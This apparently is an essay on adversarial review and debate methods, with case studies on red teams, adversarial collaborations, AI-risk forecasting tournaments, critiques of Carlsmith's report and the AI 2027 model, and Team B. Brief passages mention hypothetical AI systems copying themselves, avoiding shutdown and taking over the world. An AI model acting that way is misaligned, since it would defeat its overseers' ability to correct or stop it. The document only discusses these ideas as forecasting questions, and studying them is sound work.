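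| Devil's advocate | A member of the group who has the job of disagreeing | Argues against the group's view, whatever they really think |
| Red team | People who play the part of an opponent | Try to make a plan or a system fail |
| Adversarial review | People who doubt the conclusion | Look for errors in someone else's work |
| Adversarial collaboration | People on both sides of a dispute | Design a test together and agree beforehand what its results would mean |

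A red team is most useful when it has a specific plan to challenge. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians after officials mistook their target for a suicide bomber. According to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, the Defense Department later concluded that a red team challenging the decision might have prevented the strike. A red team could similarly play generals who want to overthrow a proposed world federation. This would help show whether the federation could last, but not whether anyone would create it.

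### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissent works better than an appointed devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Depending on the condition, a third person also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The experimenters wrote all the arguments in advance and used the same ones for the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate. Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

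The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it mattered if the group knew the advocate's real opinion, and also measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate.

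In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a lone dissenter can free others from the pressure of a unanimous majority even when the dissenter is wrong. The experiments behind these claims are a good reason to recruit critics who sincerely doubt a forecast. But they measured thoughts and solutions in small groups, so we don't know how much sincere dissent would improve the accuracy of a forecast for 2300.

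### The steps of an adversarial collaboration

Each side begins by summarizing the other's arguments, revising the summary until the other side accepts it. This can reveal that they have been using a word differently. If one side uses "singleton" to mean a world dictatorship, while the other also counts a self-enforcing moral code, they may disagree less than they thought.

Next, they list the premises they dispute. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on AI risk, classifies premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Whether a union that its members can leave counts as a singleton is a definitional question. How long past empires lasted is a factual question, and whether surveillance would have made them last longer is a causal one. Whether peace is worth a loss of liberty is a moral question, which no historical data can settle.

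The two sides then agree on a test and an arbiter whom both trust. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter in 2001 when Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tested whether asking about frequencies removes the conjunction fallacy. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), some arbiters say they negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads. One hid the experimental conditions from herself while she analyzed the data.

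In an adversarial collaboration, each side records before the test which results would change its mind, and by how much. Since nobody can run an experiment on a singleton, a collaboration about one might look for a crux, a question whose answer would change the estimates of people who disagree. For example, two forecasters might consider whether, by 2035, an international agency will have the power to inspect any large data center in the United States or China.

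| | Forecaster who expects a singleton | Forecaster who doubts it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a singleton by 2300 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the agency has this power by 2035 | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a singleton if it does | 70% | 37% |
| Chance of a singleton if it doesn't | 50% | 7% |

They now differ by 50 percentage points. Learning whether the agency has the power will narrow the gap to 33 points if it does and 43 if it doesn't.

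This works because the two forecasters disagree about the agency as well as about the singleton. Each forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer, weighted by the chance they give that answer. If both gave the agency the same chance, the average gap between them would therefore stay at 50 points, and one answer could narrow it only if the other widened it.

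### What happens to the participants' beliefs

Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they hadn't, and 41 percent that the answer was complicated. No one said the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Still, 27 said they would take part in another, and most thought the research was better than their other work.

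All 29 survey responses came from projects that had led to publications or were close to publication. People who had abandoned a collaboration did not respond, so we can't use the survey to estimate how often collaborations fail.

Several participants had learned when each theory holds rather than which one is right. Bowes and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They disagreed about whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither group are especially slow to change beliefs in response to evidence. After two preregistered studies with 6,181 people, they subtitled their article "The answer depends on the question."

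### Two theories of consciousness

An adversarial collaboration by the Cogitate consortium compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and probably arises mainly toward the back of the brain.

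*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, which leading proponents of both theories helped to write. They agreed on what each theory predicted and which results would count as a failure. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people who viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skull in 34. They used a third of the data to refine their methods and the rest for the final test.

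Both theories had some successes and a serious failure. As integrated information theory predicts, activity toward the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image. But the theory also requires the areas there to stay synchronized, and they did not. Workspace theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appears and another when it disappears, and the second burst was mostly missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether the image was a face or an object, but little about which way it was facing.

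The dispute continued afterwards. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could keep a theory's mathematical core and change their claim about where in the brain it applies. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice.

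The need to agree on a test can also lead the two sides to choose a less relevant one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that researchers may settle for a side issue because they need a question on which every theory makes a prediction. Wendt and a realist might likewise agree to study voting at the United Nations, although neither thinks the votes will decide whether a world state forms.

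### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting human extinction is closer to reasoning about a singleton, because both outcomes are distant and unprecedented. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 to compare such forecasts. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war.

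*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament's organizers hoped experts and superforecasters would converge, but in most categories they did not. At the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. This may be weaker evidence about the effects of debate than it seems, because one participant later recalled that their subgroup had hardly argued.

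By 2025, 38 of the shorter-term forecasts could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the scores that AI systems later reached on three tests.

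| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts did better on these questions, but forecasting test scores more accurately doesn't show that they were right about extinction. More debate might not have helped, because the superforecasters could have adopted the experts' view completely and still underestimated AI progress.

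### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller, more intensive collaboration in April and May 2023. Its 2024 report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics read background material, debated online and by video, and searched for cruxes. They used "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

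| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

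All the estimates are medians. The difference between the groups' estimates for 2100 shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The skeptics' arguments may therefore have caused little of the change.

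Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining disagreement. The two groups largely agreed that AI could eventually do great harm, but the skeptics expected the danger to come much later. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

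One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But the institute expected the answer to narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have assumed that their peers would respond to good evidence, but they may also have wanted to agree with people they respect.

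*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the later journal version of the study. The study included only 22 people, and the concerned participants came through referrals from its funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism community. Other people might have converged more. Still, anyone who organizes a similar debate about singletons should be prepared for eight weeks of discussion to show why people disagree without bringing them to agreement.

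### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Reviewers can also criticize a finished forecast without designing a test together. Open Philanthropy asked various people to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which multiplied the probabilities of six steps to reach an estimate of about 5 percent. Twelve reviewers agreed to publish their reviews and their own estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002 percent, and the AI researcher Nate Soares estimated more than 77 percent.

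Comparing the estimates for each of the six steps shows where such differences come from. Thorstad gave a 0.1 percent chance to the step that safe AI systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, while Carlsmith gave it 40 percent.

The exchanges in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* produced at least one correction. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that anyone confident that a trillionfold increase in computing power would be enough for advanced AI should also see a substantial chance that a millionfold increase would be enough. Carlsmith admitted that he had misread the argument and promised to edit his reply. The correction made little difference to his forecast, because he was less confident about the trillionfold increase in the first place.

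The dispute about the report's structure remained. Ben Garfinkel's estimates for the steps multiplied to 0.4 percent, but he would have guessed a couple of percent, and he wondered whether the number of steps had lowered his total. Carlsmith shared this concern. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, argued that survival also requires many things to go right, so a forecaster could just as well multiply their probabilities.

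In 2023, superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment reviewed the report too. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that their overall estimate was 1 percent. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three steps and lower ones to the last three. For instance, they put the chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity at 5 percent, while he put it at 40 percent.

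The group's median answers for the six steps multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of its median overall estimate of 1 percent. A product of medians doesn't have to equal the median of the totals, but anyone who quotes the 1 percent should know that the answers to the separate steps suggest a lower number.

Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but did not move far toward theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much a good short-term record should count on a long-term question.

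### The growth curve in AI 2027

A public critique can also focus on a model's equations. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, AI systems take over the world, which would be close to a machine singleton. The group also published a computer model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined that model. Its author, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, could read and rerun the code, which was only about 300 lines long.

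The most disputed assumption concerned the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length takes 10 percent less time than the doubling before. If the first one takes T months, then *n* doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If T is 5 months, 10 doublings take 33 months, 20 take 44, 40 take 49, and an infinite number would take only 50. Going from 10 doublings to 20 makes the tasks about a thousand times longer but adds less than a year. So the assumption about the curve nearly determines the date, however far AI still has to go.

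Other people could check this too. *The practical value of flawed models*, written by an admirer of titotal's critique, had already rerun the model with almost no chance of this accelerating growth, because the assumption looked suspicious.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared. By then he had released a new version of the model, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland still called the model the "least bad" one available and argued that publishing a flawed model lets others criticize and improve it. titotal answers this kind of defense by arguing that nobody should base decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or fits existing data well.

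They also disagreed about how good that fit has to be. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's article but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. It also objects to the word "bad" in the article's title, which has no bearing on whether the equations are right.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model did. The group said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. titotal had criticized the earlier treatment of this speedup, though the group may have changed it for other reasons.

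In early 2026, the group graded the predictions *AI 2027 * made for 2025. It found that progress on quantitative measures had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, three years of predicted progress would take more than four and a half years. Because the group graded its own predictions, an outsider might have scored the vaguer ones differently. One slower year also doesn't show whether later doublings will speed up, which was the main disagreement between titotal and the group.

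### Team B and one-sided reviewers

In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush allowed panels of outside experts to challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, Team B, studied Soviet strategy under the historian Richard Pipes. According to its own report, the organizers had deliberately picked people who took a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

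Some of its criticisms were reasonable. It warned that American analysts might assume Soviet leaders thought as they did, and in the 1960s the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. But the panel treated a lack of evidence as a sign of danger. It found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that one might already be in use. It also expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, more than twice the actual number.

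There was no corresponding panel of experts who thought the CIA was already exaggerating. In 1989, the agency reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had overstated how quickly Soviet nuclear forces would modernize. Team B had therefore raised estimates that were already too high. Similarly, if all the reviewers of a singleton model think its estimate is too low, they will look for missing routes to a singleton and may overlook reasons the routes already in the model would fail.

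### Shared assumptions, persuasion and false balance

Choosing critics from both sides doesn't help test an assumption that both sides share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent, so they had little reason to question each other about this. In a debate about singletons, the organizer could ask both sides to list the premises they share and then find another critic who rejects one of those premises.

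A good debater may also persuade people for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or an AI system and then guessed which it had been. Those who thought they had debated an AI moved further toward their opponent's position. The belief may have made them easier to persuade, or they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Only the first would be a problem, because it would mean that an argument's effect depended on who seemed to be making it. Written exchanges reduce the advantage of a confident speaker, and a judge can read them without knowing the writers' names.

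Giving each side the same number of critics can also make a weak position look strong. If 19 of 20 qualified people find the same mistake in a model, a debate between one of them and the twentieth will look evenly matched. Averaging one critic's estimate of 60 percent with another's 10 percent to get 35 percent doesn't help, because the result depends on who was invited. A report should therefore say how common each view is among qualified people, but weigh each view by the evidence for it.

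### A review for a singleton model

The following design could apply to the two-state model of a singleton, in which *p* is the yearly chance that a singleton forms and *q* is the yearly chance that it collapses.

| Part of the review | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selection | Someone other than the author chooses two critics who think formation is more likely than the model implies and two who think it less likely |
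| First estimates | The critics record their own probabilities before they read the model |
| Access | They receive all the data, the code and a list of the assumptions |
| Premises | Historians and political scientists judge whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| Calculations | A programmer who doesn't know which result the author expected reruns the code from the original data |
| Payment | Everyone receives the same fixed fee for the same work, whatever they conclude |
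| Publication | The reviews and the author's replies appear together, even if the critics reject the model |

The critics should also include people who disagree about *q*, since the estimates of formation and durability can be wrong in different directions. The review of the premises should be separate from the code review, because a programmer can check the code without knowing anything about empires, and a historian can find a bad assumption without reading the code. If the sponsor offers a bonus for finding errors, it should be the same whether the error makes a singleton look too likely or too unlikely.

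The budget should allow 320 hours for the four critics, assuming each spends 80, as the median skeptic did in the AI collaboration. The sponsor should also publish the critics' anonymized forecasts and the code for analyzing them, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its study of AI risk in the public repository *adversarial-collab*.

The author should then answer each objection in a log that shows how the objection affects the result. In this invented log, *p* starts at 0.001 and *q* at 0.0053, so the world spends 16 percent of the time under a singleton.

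| Objection | Author's reply | Share of time under a singleton if the objection is right |
|---|---|---:|
| The data omit surviving empires, and including them lowers *q* to 0.004 | Accepted | 20% |
| The model ignores takeovers using AI, so *p* should be 0.002 | Disputed | 27% |
| Nuclear weapons prevent conquest, so *p* should be 0.0005 | Disputed | 9% |
| Some of the "singletons" are unions that members can leave | Accepted, and the author has changed the definition | No change |

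The third column shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. Once the author accepts the lower *q*, the main result becomes 20 percent, and the two disputed values of *p* give 33 and 11 percent. The author should report all three figures, and the critics on each side should name an event they expect within ten years if their value of *p* is right.
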